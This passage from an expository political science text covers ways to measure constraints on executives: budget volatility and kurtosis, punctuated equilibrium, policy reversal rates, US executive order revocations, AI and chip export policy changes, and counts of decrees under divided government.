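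Government spending looks more volatile in small economies for reasons unrelated to politics. Staffing one new hospital can noticeably raise spending in a country of 100,000 people, but hardly affects the total in a country of 50 million. Albuquerque found less volatile spending in bigger EU countries, and Agnello and Sousa found the same for countries with larger populations. Researchers comparing Malta with Germany should therefore account for size before drawing conclusions about their parliaments.

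Commodity prices can also inflate the residual. Arroyo Marioli and Vasishtha, in *Fiscal Policy Procyclicality and Volatility in Commodity-Exporting Emerging and Developing Economies*, estimate that fiscal policy is about 40 percent more volatile in commodity exporters than in other emerging and developing economies. When the oil price doubles, an exporter's tax revenue can rise much faster than its output. If the government spends the windfall, an equation that adjusts only for output growth leaves much of the increase in the residual.

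Arroyo Marioli and colleagues left such changes in their main measure because they were studying the harm that unstable budgets do, and a budget driven by oil prices is still unstable. An analyst interested in vetoes would want to remove at least some of these changes. It is hard to say how many, because a strong legislature might have refused to let the government spend the windfall.

Many important policies barely change the budget total. Fatás and Mihov's spending data cover public employees' pay and the government's purchases of goods and services. They leave out pensions and benefits, so a president could double the state pension without directly changing the figure. Arroyo Marioli and colleagues partly fix this by also measuring revenue, the budget balance and total spending before interest payments. But a government that moves half its housing budget to the police leaves all of those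 totals unchanged. Other major decisions require almost no spending, such as El Salvador's dismissal of its constitutional judges in 2021.

Researchers can also measure volatility in policies other than public spending. *Explaining policy volatility in developing countries*, which covers 1970 to 1999, combines economic policy variables into separate indicators of fiscal, macroeconomic and development policy. Macroeconomic policy was more volatile in countries with weaker political constraints, presidential systems and less stable governments. This makes it less likely that the link between vetoes and volatility is limited to public spending, though the data don't cover court appointments or police powers.

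News coverage is a faster source. Scott Baker, Nicholas Bloom and Steven Davis built an index of policy uncertainty from newspaper reports, which researchers can update every month. In April 2025 President Trump announced tariffs on most US trading partners by executive order, and a week later he suspended the higher rates for most of them. Newspapers covered both decisions immediately, although neither was a change in government spending. But US policy was also intensely uncertain in 2011, when the Republican House of Representatives refused to raise the federal debt limit without spending cuts. In 2025 businesses had to guess what the president would do on his own authority, while in 2011 they had to guess whether the president and a chamber that could block him would reach a deal. The index can be high in both situations, so it cannot by itself show whether anyone is constraining the executive.

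## Long stillness and sudden jumps in budgets

Two governments' budgets can have the same standard deviation even if one government adjusts its spending a little every year and the other leaves it alone for a decade and then changes it abruptly. The difference matters because vetoes may produce the second pattern, by blocking changes to a policy until the pressure for change becomes too strong.

Jones, Sulkin and Larsen (2003), in *Policy Punctuations in American Political Institutions*, give the example of Social Security, the US public pension system. Congress made only two very minor changes to it between 1939 and 1950, although Presidents Roosevelt and Truman urged reform, advisory commissions supported it, and members of Congress introduced 54 bills in 1941 alone. In August 1950 Truman signed a law that raised benefits by 77 percent and covered far more people. Real spending on the system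 rose by 71 percent in two years.

Jones and colleagues compare this with an earthquake. Friction holds two plates of the earth's crust together while pressure builds, and then they slip all at once. In politics the friction comes from the effort of reaching a decision, such as bargaining to win a majority in both chambers. Suppose the need for pensions grows by one point a year, but a deal takes so much effort that politicians attempt one only when spending is ten points too low. Spending then stays level for nine years and jumps in the tenth.

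Slow pressure turns into a jump only when there is a veto and negotiating a change takes effort. In the earlier model of policy on a line, where negotiating takes no effort, spending starts to rise as soon as the chamber wants slightly more than the status quo. Political scientists call the alternation of long stillness and sudden change *punctuated equilibrium*.

### Measuring the shape of change

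*Kurtosis* measures how much a few extreme values dominate a set of numbers. It is the average of each value's distance from the mean raised to the fourth power, divided by the square of the variance. Because of the fourth power, a value ten times as far from the mean as another counts 10,000 times as much. A normal distribution, or bell curve, has a kurtosis of 3. Budget changes usually have a higher kurtosis, with many tiny changes, a few huge ones and fewer moderate ones than a bell curve would have.

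The table shows ten years of invented changes in two housing budgets.

| Pattern | Yearly changes (percent) | Standard deviation | Kurtosis | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Regular adjustment | 2, −1, 0, −4, 2, 4, −2, 1, 0, −2 | 2.2 | 2.3 | 0.13 |
| Stillness and jumps | 0, 0, 0, 0, 5, 0, 0, 0, −5, 0 | 2.2 | 5.0 | 1.00 |

*L-kurtosis* measures much the same thing but gives extreme values less weight. For any four changes, put in order, the calculation takes the gap between the outer two and subtracts three times the gap between the middle two. L-kurtosis is the average result over all sets of four, divided by twice the average gap between any two changes. It is about 0 for evenly spread values and 0.123 for a normal distribution, and its maximum is 1. The second budget reaches the maximum because the middle two of any four changes are both zero.

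Ten values are too few for a reliable estimate of the volatility of total spending, and the total does not change when money moves from housing to the police. Researchers therefore calculate the yearly change in every budget category, such as defence or care of the elderly, and pool the results. The move then appears as a cut and an increase, and a few years of budgets supply hundreds of observations.

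Pooling also makes high kurtosis ambiguous, because a budget with ten calm categories and one erratic one can have it even if no category alternates between stillness and jumps. Jones and colleagues accept that their pooled data may mix different processes, although the pattern remained when they used broader categories. *How Robust are Distributional Findings of Punctuated Equilibrium* (2014) likewise found only small differences in the shape of US budget changes after excluding potentially misleading series.

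### Costlier decisions and larger jumps

If a government responded in proportion to many independent pieces of information, its policy changes would roughly follow a bell curve, which has a kurtosis of 3. Jones and colleagues expected friction to raise kurtosis above 3, and to raise it most where decisions are hardest to reach. They tested this on American data, some of it going back to the nineteenth century.

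Average kurtosis was 6.4 for elections, the stock market and *New York Times* coverage of politics. It was 22.8 for congressional hearings, specialist reporting on Congress, executive orders and laws, and 72.4 for two series of federal budgets. Apart from the budgets, the policy data count items on each topic, such as the number of health laws passed in a year. They measure how sharply attention moved between topics but give little information about how much any single law changed.

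The middle group fit the pattern less well. Hearings scored between 28 and 30 and laws only 24, although scheduling a hearing is much easier than passing a law. Executive orders scored 9.8, slightly below newspaper coverage. Sample kurtosis is very sensitive to a few extreme values, so this low score is weak evidence that a president who needs no vote in Congress can adjust more smoothly. When the researchers also fitted curves to the tails of each distribution, laws were the most punctuated of these series and executive orders came second, ahead of hearings.

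Friction from vetoes can't account for all of this. Nobody has a veto over share prices, yet the Dow Jones index had a kurtosis of 7.6. Jones and colleagues attribute such results to limited attention, since people tend to overlook new information until they can't ignore it and then react strongly. Budgets had about three times the kurtosis of other laws, even though large budget changes need the same agreement between Congress and the president. The researchers think this is because budget offices follow routines that resist change. They add that bandwagons, in which one decision sets off others, can produce the same extreme values without any friction.

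Comparisons between democracies also support the friction explanation. Baumgartner, Mortensen and colleagues (2009) found that friction increased at later stages of the policy process in the United States, Belgium and Denmark. They followed all the main policy issues through several institutions in each country, so the pattern is unlikely to result from the institutions facing different problems. Jones, Baumgartner and colleagues (2009), in *A General Empirical Law of Public Budgets*, found the same general shape in the budget changes of European and North American democracies. The changes were more extreme under some formal institutions than others, but the researchers thought the shape itself probably came from how people and organizations process information.

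### Few vetoes and even larger jumps

Most studies have found that spending changes less smoothly under rulers who face few vetoes, the opposite of what we would expect if vetoes were the main cause of punctuated budgets. Lam and Chan (2015), in *How Authoritarianism Intensifies Punctuated Equilibrium*, found that Hong Kong's budget changes were less extreme in more democratic periods. Chan and Zhao (2016), in *Punctuated Equilibrium and the Information Disadvantage of Authoritarianism*, found significantly more intense punctuation in China than the theory would predict for a state where minorities have so few ways to obstruct change. Sebők and Berki, in *Punctuated equilibrium through autocracy and democracy*, reached a similar conclusion from 2,892 observations of Hungarian spending over 155 years.

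Baumgartner, Carammia and colleagues (2017), in *Budgetary change in authoritarian and democratic regimes*, compared freer and less free periods within four countries. This holds constant many differences between countries, such as size and culture. For Russia, Turkey and Brazil they used the ratings of Freedom House, an American organization that scores political rights and civil liberties. For Malta they compared British colonial rule with later periods.

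| Country | Less free period | L-kurtosis | Freer period | L-kurtosis |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Russia | 2004–2006, 2010–2014 | 0.515 | 1998–2003 | 0.446 |
| Turkey | 1970–1972, 1979–2004 | 0.706 | 1973–1978 | 0.657 |
| Brazil | 1972–1985, 1995–2001 | 0.354 | 2002–2010 | 0.321 |
| Malta | To 1921 | 0.652 | 2001–2011 | 0.483 |

L-kurtosis was lower in the freer period in all four countries. In Malta, the period of colonial self-government from 1922 fell between the less free and freer periods, at 0.569. If freedom made no difference, all four countries would show lower L-kurtosis in the freer period by chance about one time in sixteen. The differences are small outside Malta, and in Brazil ordinary kurtosis was higher in the freer period (231) than in the less free one (87).

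The periods also do not perfectly separate dictatorship from democracy. Brazil's less free years combine military rule with seven years of elected government, because Freedom House rated both "Partly Free". Baumgartner and colleagues repeated the analysis with other ways of classifying regimes, and the results still favoured their conclusion overall. Removing years of economic turmoil in Brazil and Turkey made no substantive difference. Gaps in the records are harder to deal with, because an authoritarian government may withhold figures for the years when it changed spending most.

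The L-kurtosis of budgets differs much more between countries than between regimes. Turkey's budget was more punctuated when the country was free than Russia's was when it was not, and Brazil's was less punctuated in its less free years than Malta's was in its years as an independent democracy. Rey, Epp and Baumgartner (2015) also found wide variation in budget kurtosis among 26 OECD countries. L-kurtosis alone is therefore a poor indicator of how free a country is.

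### Poor information or institutional friction

The usual explanation for sudden jumps in authoritarian budgets is that rulers learn about problems too late. Chan and Zhao describe how Chinese officials' careers depend on meeting targets set by the Communist Party, which gives them a reason to report success and hide trouble from their superiors. Censorship removes other sources of warning. The leadership may therefore leave a policy alone until discontent threatens its own survival, and then use its power to change course drastically. Opposition parties, journalists and campaigners in a democracy can obstruct policy, but they also draw attention to problems while a modest adjustment is still enough.

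China's regions offer a useful test because they share a political system but differ in how openly people express discontent. Chan and Zhao found more intense punctuation in regions with fewer labour disputes, their measure of discontent. The information explanation predicts this if disputes alert officials to problems, and differences in formal vetoes are an unlikely cause. But labour disputes are an imperfect measure of what officials know, because they also depend on a region's industries and wealth.

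Evidence from Hong Kong is mixed. Xiao, Wang and Liu (2020), in *Budgetary punctuations*, associated the growth of democratic institutions there with more friction and larger jumps in spending. They examined cases in which legislators used their new blocking power to filibuster capital projects. *Policy agendas and regime liberalisation*, which covers Hong Kong from 1975 to 2016, helps explain why the effects of liberalisation are hard to separate. As more parties enter politics, bargaining becomes harder, but the government also receives more information.

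The 2017 comparison of regimes therefore measures a net effect. When Russia became less free, the government probably faced fewer obstacles but also received less reliable information. More punctuated budgets suggest that the loss of information mattered more, if nothing else important changed. Baumgartner and colleagues reject the hypothesis that autocracies budget more smoothly because they face less friction. Their conclusion is reasonable for the overall result in these four countries, but vetoes may still have caused some of the jumps in the freer periods.

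Some jumps may have little to do with either explanation. *Policy Punctuations and Issue Diversity on the Chinese Government Agenda, 1949-2022* found that large shifts in China's laws and five-year plans were especially common when the leadership changed. A new leader may discover problems the previous one ignored, or may simply want something different and have the power to do it. *An Integrated Theory of Budgetary Politics and Some Empirical Tests* (Jones, Zalányi and Érdi, 2014) linked the main breaks in US federal spending since 1791 to wars and economic collapse.

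### Reading a single jump

A budget can stay level for years and then jump whether or not a country has a veto player. Suppose a housing shortage grows by one point a year in three countries. In the first, a chamber of parliament uses its veto to block extra spending until the shortage reaches ten points. In the second, the ruler needs nobody's consent but hears about the shortage only when protests begin, also at ten points. In the third, the ruler also needs nobody's consent and has known about the shortage all along, but acts only in the tenth year. All three budgets stay level for nine years and then jump by ten points.

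This weakens the earlier argument that a large policy change is good evidence of an unconstrained government. The example there made a large change five times as likely without a veto player (one year in four) as with one (one year in twenty). If pressure for change builds up under a veto player and makes large changes more common, say one year in eight, the ratio falls to two. If the unconstrained ruler is so badly informed that he also makes large changes only one year in eight, the ratio is one, and a large change is not evidence either way.

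The events before a jump can help show whether opponents had been blocking change or nobody could stop the decision. Eleven years of bills, hearings and commission reports preceded the Social Security law of 1950, so opponents had probably been blocking reform. El Salvador's bitcoin bill reached the Assembly three days after Bukele announced it, which looks more like a decision that nobody could stop. The same check would help with a sudden speed-up in executive action. But a lack of failed proposals is weaker evidence in a dictatorship, where people may have been afraid to make any.

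Knowing which budgets grew also helps, and kurtosis does not measure this. *Political Economy Of Budgeting Under Autocratization* (2025) found that as Turkey became more authoritarian under President Recep Tayyip Erdoğan, control over budgeting became more centralized and spending shifted towards the executive office. A jump in the president's own budget is more suggestive of unchecked power than an equal jump in pensions, but it does not prove that nobody could have blocked it.

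## How often policies are reversed, and by whom

The record of a reversal normally gives the date, the policy and the person or body that undid it, whereas budget figures rarely show who allowed a sudden change. The simplest summary of these records is the *reversal rate*, the number of reversals divided by the number of policy-years at risk. Each policy adds one policy-year for every year it is in force, until someone reverses it.

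Suppose a researcher follows 20 rules for four years, and the government repeals 8 of them at the end of the second year. The 12 surviving rules contribute 48 policy-years and the other 8 contribute 16, for a total of 64. Eight reversals in 64 policy-years is a rate of 0.125 per policy-year, or one reversal for every eight years that a rule is in force.

The share of rules repealed, 40 percent, is easier to calculate but depends heavily on how long the researcher tracks each rule. If the government had adopted ten more rules a year before the study ended and kept them all, the share would fall to 27 percent, even though the older rules were just as likely to be repealed. The reversal rate would fall less, to 0.108.

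A reversal rate still hides how the risk of repeal changes as a policy ages. In the example, the risk was 40 percent at the end of year two and zero at all other times, perhaps because of an election. *Survival analysis*, which medical researchers use to study how long patients live, can measure these changes. For each age, researchers calculate what share of the policies that have lasted that long end at that point. A policy still in force when the study stops counts as having lasted at least until then, so they don't have to discard it or guess when it will end. They can also compare policies of the same age in different circumstances, such as before and after a change of president.

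In *Political Learning from Rare Events*, Carpenter and Lewis (2004) found that the risk of termination for US federal agencies created between 1946 and 1997 peaked about five years after an agency's creation. They argue that politicians close an agency only after learning about it. A government with many five-year-old agencies could therefore close more agencies than a government with older ones, even if both were equally free to close them.

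### Who undid the policy

A raw count of reversals mixes events with opposite meanings. In a *successor's reversal*, a new executive undoes a policy it inherited. In a *self-reversal*, an executive undoes its own policy. In an *imposed reversal*, a court or legislature undoes the executive's policy against its wishes, as the US Supreme Court did with President Trump's emergency tariffs.

Suppose two presidents each issue 20 orders, and 6 of each president's orders are reversed. The first president changed his mind and withdrew all six himself, while courts struck down the second president's six. The number of reversals is the same, but only the second president faced a check on his power.

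When leaders reverse their own policies or a predecessor's, this suggests weak constraint, because no one blocked either the policy or its reversal. A reversal imposed on a leader shows that a constraint worked. But if a president withdraws an order the day before a court is due to rule on it, the court probably caused the reversal, even though the record attributes it to the president.

Reversals by Congress also need careful classification. Under the Congressional Review Act, Congress can cancel a recent regulation by simple majorities, but the president can veto the resolution. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's *2025 Regulatory Year in Review* (2026) describes the Act as one of the ways an incoming president tries to undo a predecessor's work. When Congress cancels the previous administration's rule and the new president willingly signs the resolution, the reversal is a successor's, even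 though it required a vote in Congress.

Imposed reversals are also too rare to be the only measure. In *Judging the Margins*, Thunberg (2015) examined cases about executive orders in the US Courts of Appeals from 1943 to 2013. He notes that courts seldom declare an order void and more often define the limits of what a president may do under it. A count of orders struck down would miss these limits.

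### Revoking executive orders

A president can revoke an earlier executive order by signing a new one, so these orders are useful for studying reversals when nobody else has a legal veto. Thrower (2017), in *To Revoke or Not Revoke*, applied survival analysis to the US executive orders that presidents revoked between 1937 and 2013. She expected an order to be more likely to be revoked when the sitting president disagreed with the one who signed it. She also expected orders signed under divided government to last longer, because a president who faces a hostile Congress has reason to be moderate. Her results supported the theory.

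In *Executive Action that Lasts*, Lowande and Poznansky repeated the analysis with corrected data and extended it to early 2021. Presidents had revoked about 1,600 of roughly 6,500 orders, or a quarter. One order that Ronald Reagan signed in 1986 accounted for more than 360 revocations, about 23 percent of those in Thrower's data. The White House described all the orders on Reagan's list as obsolete or inactive, so revoking them changed very little policy.

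The corrected data generally supported Thrower's findings when the researchers used her original model. But they could make most of the effects positive, negative or insignificant by changing which other variables they included. The most robust result was that presidents revoke more orders from predecessors they disagree with. Because this result reflects what presidents want to undo, it provides little evidence about whether anyone could stop them.

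In a simpler analysis, Lowande and Poznansky looked only at the next full presidential term. The average order had an 11 percent chance of being revoked in that term, and having a president from the other party raised the chance by about 4.5 percentage points. Most orders therefore survived the term even under a president from the other party, who could have revoked them with just a signature.

*Between Two Fires*, a manuscript, finds that opponents without a legal veto can affect revocations. It covers 2,951 non-ceremonial orders from 1955 to 2013 and counts 972 revocations. In an average year, an order had about a 1.1 percent chance of being revoked. The odds were 86 percent lower under divided government than when the president's party controlled Congress, and 83 percent lower when 46 percent of the public disapproved of the president than when 28 percent did.

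If these estimates are right, reversal rates can reveal effective veto power that a formal count would miss. Congress can punish a president for an unwelcome revocation by holding hearings, cutting a programme's funds or delaying his nominees. Divided government had no significant effect on amendments, which fits the idea that opponents save their effort for large changes, since amendments usually change less. The results deserve some caution, though, because they come from a model with many political variables, and the corrected version of Thrower's data showed how much modelling choices can matter.

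Counts of revocations also depend on the counting rules. James Pfiffner and Joshua Lee found that later presidents had reversed only 508 of the 4,244 orders issued from Harry Truman to Barack Obama, or 12 percent (*Trump pledged to reverse Obama's executive orders*, Good Authority, 2017). Reversals were barely more common after a change of party. Their highest total for any president is 64, so they must have left out most of the orders on Reagan's 1986 list.

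Early 2025 was unusual by any of these standards. Trump revoked 91 of Joe Biden's executive orders in January and February, 67 of them in one order on his first day, according to Lawfare's *Understanding Executive Orders 14148 and 14236*. A later order, reproduced in Ballotpedia's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025), puts the first-day total at 78 because it also counts presidential memoranda. Lawfare calls the first-day order the largest set of revocations in a single order, but one of Reagan's was larger. Reagan's order revoked obsolete orders, while Trump's revoked recent policies. Trump's pace was also new. Biden had revoked 42 of Trump's orders in his first 100 days, and before 2017 no president since Truman had reversed more than 22 orders in his first 60.

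This rise probably reflects greater disagreement between presidents and better preparation before they took office. It isn't evidence that presidents had escaped a legal veto over revocations, because there had never been one.

A revocation may not undo much in practice. In 1965 Lyndon Johnson ordered federal contractors not to discriminate in employment and to take affirmative action. Trump revoked that order in January 2025, but the Labor Department's regulations for carrying it out had to be rescinded separately. American Action Forum's *The 2026 Unified Agenda* (2026) still listed their rescission among the rules awaiting completion in July 2026, almost eighteen months later. Some results cannot be reversed at all. Obama ordered police forces to return certain military equipment in 2015, and Trump revoked the order in 2017. By then the Defense Department had scrapped much of the equipment,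 so the revocation had no effect on what the police received.

A policy's survival does not prove that someone protected it. *Persistent Unilateral Action* uses a formal model to show how an order can strengthen the interest groups that benefit from it and soften later opposition. A new administration may also keep a policy because it finds it useful. The GW Regulatory Studies Center reports that Trump's antitrust officials cited the value of stability when they kept the merger guidelines that Biden's officials had introduced in 2023.

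### Repealing programmes and laws

Congress normally has to pass a law to end a programme it has created, but programmes still end fairly often. Christopher Berry, Barry Burden and William Howell (2010) studied the 2,059 federal programmes established between 1971 and 2003. Cuts, alterations and eliminations were more frequent when control of Congress passed from one party to the other, according to UChicago News' *Harris School professors study the lifespan of legislation*. In an interview with the Niskanen Center, the political scientist Eric Patashnik said they estimated that a programme had a 4 to 5 percent chance of being substantially changed or ended in each year of its first decade. At that rate, between a third and two-fifths of programmes would be substantially changed or ended within ten years.

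This rate for programmes is about four times the annual rate for executive orders in *Between Two Fires*, even though presidents can plainly revoke orders more easily than Congress can end programmes. The programme figure covers only the riskiest years and includes major alterations, while many executive orders deal with routine matters that no successor cares about. Reversal rates are therefore useful for comparing similar policies over time, but a poor way to compare the vetoes that protect different kinds of policy.

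Jordan Ragusa and Nathaniel Birkhead studied repeals of major laws in *Congress in Reverse* (2020). An earlier summary of their research, LegBranch's *When Does Congress Repeal Legislation* (2015), used data from 1877 to 2012. They found that repeal was most likely when a united party regained power after a long time in the minority. For 1995, when Republicans won back both chambers, the model predicts that one standard deviation more ideological unity would have roughly tripled the probability of repeal, raising it by 208 percent, as they explained for the LSE (2015). Greater unity made no difference for a party that had controlled both chambers throughout the previous decade.

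A likely reason is that a party long in power has already repealed the laws it most disliked, while a party returning from the minority has a backlog of laws it wants to repeal. A burst of repeals can therefore follow a long period when change was blocked, as jumps in budgets can.

Failed repeals can be even more informative. By 2017, Republicans had held more than fifty symbolic votes against the Affordable Care Act, Obama's health insurance law, and they controlled the presidency and both chambers of Congress. But three Republican senators joined the Democrats to defeat the last repeal bill by 51 votes to 49. A count of reversals omits this episode, and a formal count of veto players adjusted for party control might have included none in the Senate, even though a few members of the president's own party had effective veto power.

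Evidence from US treaties suggests that giving others a veto over making a commitment can also help it last. A president needs the consent of two-thirds of the Senate for a treaty, but can conclude many international agreements without it. Nyarko's *Giving the Treaty a Purpose* uses survival analysis to show that treaties are more durable than executive agreements, and attributes the difference to how politically difficult it is to win the Senate's consent. Presidents may also choose treaties for commitments they already expect to last, so the Senate's effect is hard to isolate.

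### US policy on AI and chip exports

US policy on AI has changed direction repeatedly since 2023, and the executive made almost all the changes. The table groups the main steps by policy. The H20 and H200 are AI chips made by the American company Nvidia, which designed the weaker H20 to stay within earlier limits on exports to China.

| Date | Step | Who decided | Consent required outside the executive | Type |
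|---|---|---|---|---|
| 30 October 2023 | Executive order on AI safety | Biden | None | New policy |
| 20 January 2025 | Revocation of the order | Trump | None | Successor's reversal |
| 15 January 2025 | AI diffusion rule | Biden's Commerce Department | None | New policy |
| 13 May 2025 | Announcement that Commerce would rescind the rule | Trump's Commerce Department | None | Successor's reversal |
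| 9 April 2025 | Licence requirement for H20 exports to China | Trump administration | None | New restriction |
| 14 July 2025 | Assurance that it would grant H20 licences | Trump administration | None | Self-reversal |
| 13 January 2026 | Easier licensing of H200 exports to China | Trump's Commerce Department | None | Partial successor's reversal |

Biden's 2023 order required, among other things, that developers of the most powerful AI models report their safety tests to the government. Trump revoked it just under fifteen months later. Three days after that, he signed another order directing officials to review what agencies had done under Biden's order and to remove obstacles to AI development. Recording only the revocation would overstate the change, because some of the earlier policy survived this review. In April 2025, new guidance from the White House budget office still required agencies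 to appoint chief AI officers and publish lists of the AI systems they used.

The diffusion rule would have created a worldwide licensing system for advanced AI chips, with caps on exports to most countries. The Commerce Department announced that it was ending the rule two days before companies had to comply with most of the requirements, and told officials not to enforce it. A formal notice was to follow. The date of the reversal therefore depends on whether a researcher looks for an announcement, an end to enforcement or a legal repeal. The GW Regulatory Studies Center's account of AI regulation in 2025 lists the rule's publication but not the May announcement, so a dataset built from it would miss the reversal.

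The H20 decision is the clearest self-reversal. The administration began requiring licences in April and promised to grant them in July, 96 days later. No court or vote in Congress forced the change, but China had influence without a formal veto, as the IMF did in El Salvador. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick linked the change to a trade agreement under which China would resume exports of rare-earth magnets. Chinese regulators also limited what the new policy could achieve by discouraging companies from buying the chips.

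The H200 decision loosened controls that Biden's Commerce Department had introduced in October 2022 and tightened a year later. Trump announced in December 2025 that he would allow sales to approved Chinese customers if the government received 25 percent of the proceeds. In January Commerce stopped presuming that it would refuse licences for these chips and began reviewing applications case by case. Trump had kept the controls for almost a year, so the decision also partly reversed his own policy.

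The law gives outsiders few ways to block such decisions. The Export Control Reform Act of 2018 exempts export controls from the usual public comment requirement and from most court review. Anticipated legal objections may still have changed how the government took its share of the money, though not the policy itself. In August 2025 Nvidia agreed to give the government 15 percent of its revenue from H20 sales to China. Critics said that the Constitution forbids taxes on exports and that the 2018 Act forbids licence fees. For the H200, Trump instead imposed a 25 percent tariff on chips that enter the United States on their way to other countries.

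Biden's officials had used the same freedom to introduce the controls and the diffusion rule. The reversals after January 2025 are therefore good evidence that nobody in Congress or the courts was blocking either president on these matters. They don't show that constraint had weakened between the two presidencies, because preferences had changed and the rules already allowed one side to undo the other's work.

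A reversal rate calculated from the table would be seriously misleading because it would count only policies that were reversed. The 2023 order, the diffusion rule and the H20 restriction lasted a combined 1.8 years, which gives about 1.7 reversals a year, roughly 150 times the average for executive orders. A fair rate would include every AI and chip policy in force during the period, such as the 2022 export controls, which lasted more than three years before Commerce loosened them.

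The table also leaves out a policy that Congress stopped before it began. In July 2025 the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. In December Trump used an executive order to set up a task force to challenge such laws in court and to attach AI-related conditions to some federal broadband funding. Because Congress had refused to block the state laws, the administration needed judges to block them.

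## How often executives rule by decree

After the Senate refused to block state AI laws in July 2025, President Trump moved against them by executive order. If leaders usually issue decrees because a legislature has refused them something, frequent decrees may be a sign that the legislature can still refuse. But Trump signed hundreds of other orders while his party controlled both chambers, which suggests that decrees are most common when the legislature is unlikely to object. Researchers have tested both ideas, mainly on American data, and their results depend a good deal on what they count.

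### Three ways to count decrees

The simplest measure is the number of decrees issued per year. Local 10's *THE LIST* (2025) gives 225 executive orders for Trump in 2025, a figure from the Federal Register, the US government's official journal. This count gives equal weight to an order that tried to end automatic citizenship for US-born children of certain immigrants and one that closed federal offices on 24 and 26 December.

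A *weighted count* gives important decrees more weight or leaves out trivial ones. In a 2003 book on presidential power, William Howell counted only the executive orders that the press covered or that Congress or the courts mentioned. Fang-Yi Chiou and Lawrence Rothenberg later combined 19 separate ratings, drawn from newspapers, law reviews and histories, into one score for each executive order from 1947 to 2002.

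Kaufman and Rogowski, in *Divided Government, Strategic Substitution, and Presidential Unilateralism*, extended those scores to 33,921 presidential directives issued between 1946 and 2020. They trained a model on the wording of the orders that Chiou and Rothenberg had scored, together with some directives that people had rated by hand, and used it to estimate the probability that each remaining directive was significant. They counted a directive as significant if its probability was above 0.355, which selected the top 18 percent. In an average year presidents issued 452 directives, of which 80 were significant. The number of significant directives ranged from 32 in 1968 to 309 in 2020, the first year of the pandemic.

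These weights measure the attention an order gets and its wording more directly than its effects. A little-noticed order that changes how an agency pays its contractors may matter more than one that newspapers cover heavily for a week. The model may also give the wrong weight to orders on subjects that hardly existed before 2002, because it was trained mostly on older orders.

The third version is the *decree share*, the number of decrees divided by all new binding policies. If the only other binding policies are laws, the share is decrees ÷ (decrees + laws). The table shows two invented years for which the three versions give conflicting results.

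| | Year 1 | Year 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Decrees | 40 | 40 |
| Important decrees | 10 | 4 |
| Laws | 160 | 40 |
| Decree share | 20% | 50% |

The raw count is unchanged, the weighted count has fallen by more than half, and the share has more than doubled. The share rose only because the legislature passed fewer laws, perhaps as a result of disagreement between its two chambers. The share also depends on what counts as a policy. US agencies issue thousands of regulations a year without a vote in Congress, and a researcher who treats these as decrees will get a much higher share than one who counts only the president's orders.

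### Evasion or delegation

On the *evasion* reading, executives use decrees to get around a legislature that would reject their bills. In the earlier example of policy on a line, the executive wants spending of 80, the chamber wants 40 and the status quo is 60, so no bill to raise spending can pass. If the executive is a US president who can raise spending to 80 by decree, opponents in Congress need a new law to bring it back down, and the president can veto that law unless two-thirds of each chamber vote to override. The decree changes the status quo, so the obstacles to legislation that protected the old policy now protect the new one. A president with a friendly Congress has less reason to use decrees, since a bill would pass and would be harder than a decree for a successor to undo.

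On the *delegation* reading, executives issue decrees with powers that legislatures have given them or willingly let them use. Legislatures give more freedom to executives they agree with, so decrees should be more common when the two branches agree.

Under *divided government*, when a party other than the president's controls at least one chamber of Congress, the evasion reading therefore predicts more decrees and the delegation reading predicts fewer. Howell's own model also predicts fewer. In it, Congress can pass a law against an order, and the courts will overturn an order that goes further than the law allows, so a president facing a hostile Congress attempts less.

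Bolton and Thrower (2015) argued in *Legislative Capacity and Executive Unilateralism* that either reading can be right, depending on whether Congress has the staff and information to write detailed laws. Suppose the president wants spending of 80. A hostile Congress sets it at 50 by law, while a friendly one sets it at 70. Each law lets the president adjust the figure by some amount. A hostile Congress with enough staff can keep that amount small, but one with few staff has to leave the details to the executive.

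| Congress | Spending set by law | Largest increase the law allows | President's gain from an order |
|---|---|---|---|
| Few staff, hostile | 50 | 20 | 20 |
| Few staff, friendly | 70 | 20 | 10 |
| Many staff, hostile | 50 | 3 | 3 |
| Many staff, friendly | 70 | 20 | 10 |

With a friendly Congress, the gain is only 10 because the president stops at 80. Orders take time to negotiate with agencies, so the president issues one only when the gain is worth the effort. If Congress has few staff, presidents should issue more orders when it is hostile than when it is friendly, as the evasion reading predicts. If Congress is well staffed, they should issue fewer when it is hostile.

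### American presidents and hostile Congresses

Before 1935, presidents could issue thousands of directives that Congress did not immediately know about. A law passed that year required the government to publish executive orders. Congress became much better equipped in the 1940s. In 1946 it gave its committees professional staff, expanded its research service and made agencies invite public comment before many major decisions. Its committees employed just over 300 people in 1914 and now employ more than 3,000.

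Bolton and Thrower therefore split their data at 1945 and counted the non-ceremonial executive orders issued each year. From 1905 to 1944, presidents issued 55 percent more orders under divided government than under unified government. From 1945 to 2013, they issued 10 percent fewer. These figures control for differences between presidents, war, inflation, the size of government, and the first and last years of an administration. The difference between the two periods was statistically significant. The effect of divided government also varied with the number of committee staff in Congress and how much Congress spent on itself, which supports the explanation more directly than a split at a chosen date.

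The earlier result rests on very few cases, though. The method compares years within each presidency, and only William Howard Taft, Woodrow Wilson and Herbert Hoover had both unified and divided government before 1945. All three faced a hostile chamber in their last two years, so the effects of a hostile Congress are hard to separate from those of a presidency near its end. The later result is small and somewhat fragile. It was no longer significant at the 5 percent level when Bolton and Thrower moved the split to 1946 or 1947.

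Chiou and Rothenberg (2017) also found that presidents held back when Congress disagreed with them. They compared models of whom a president has to satisfy, and their evidence favoured one in which the majority party in Congress restrains him. Barber, Bolton and Thrower (2019) tested the capacity argument on 24,232 orders by state governors. Legislative capacity varies much more among the states than in Washington, because some state legislatures are full-time bodies with large staffs and others meet for only a few months. The results again indicated that an opposing legislature restrains executives mainly when it has the resources to do so.

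By this point the evidence seemed to favour delegation, at least for modern presidents. But these studies counted executive orders, and presidents have other instruments. A *presidential memorandum* can direct officials in the same way, and the Justice Department's lawyers advised in 2000 that a presidential directive has the same legal effect whether or not it is called an executive order. The law requires publication of executive orders and proclamations (formal public declarations) but not of memoranda, which also get less press coverage. Andrew Rudalevige studied 237 executive orders that were proposed between 1945 and 2001 but never issued, and found that about 18 percent later appeared in another form, such as a memorandum.

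Kaufman and Rogowski suspected that presidents switch to these quieter instruments when Congress is hostile. Executive orders and proclamations made up 68 percent of significant directives under unified government and 58 percent under divided government. After accounting for differences between presidents, policy areas and other circumstances, the gap was 4 to 7 percentage points. For directives too minor to attract scrutiny, the choice of instrument barely depended on who controlled Congress, as one would expect if presidents switch to avoid scrutiny.

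They then counted all significant directives together. The table converts the results of their full model into percentages.

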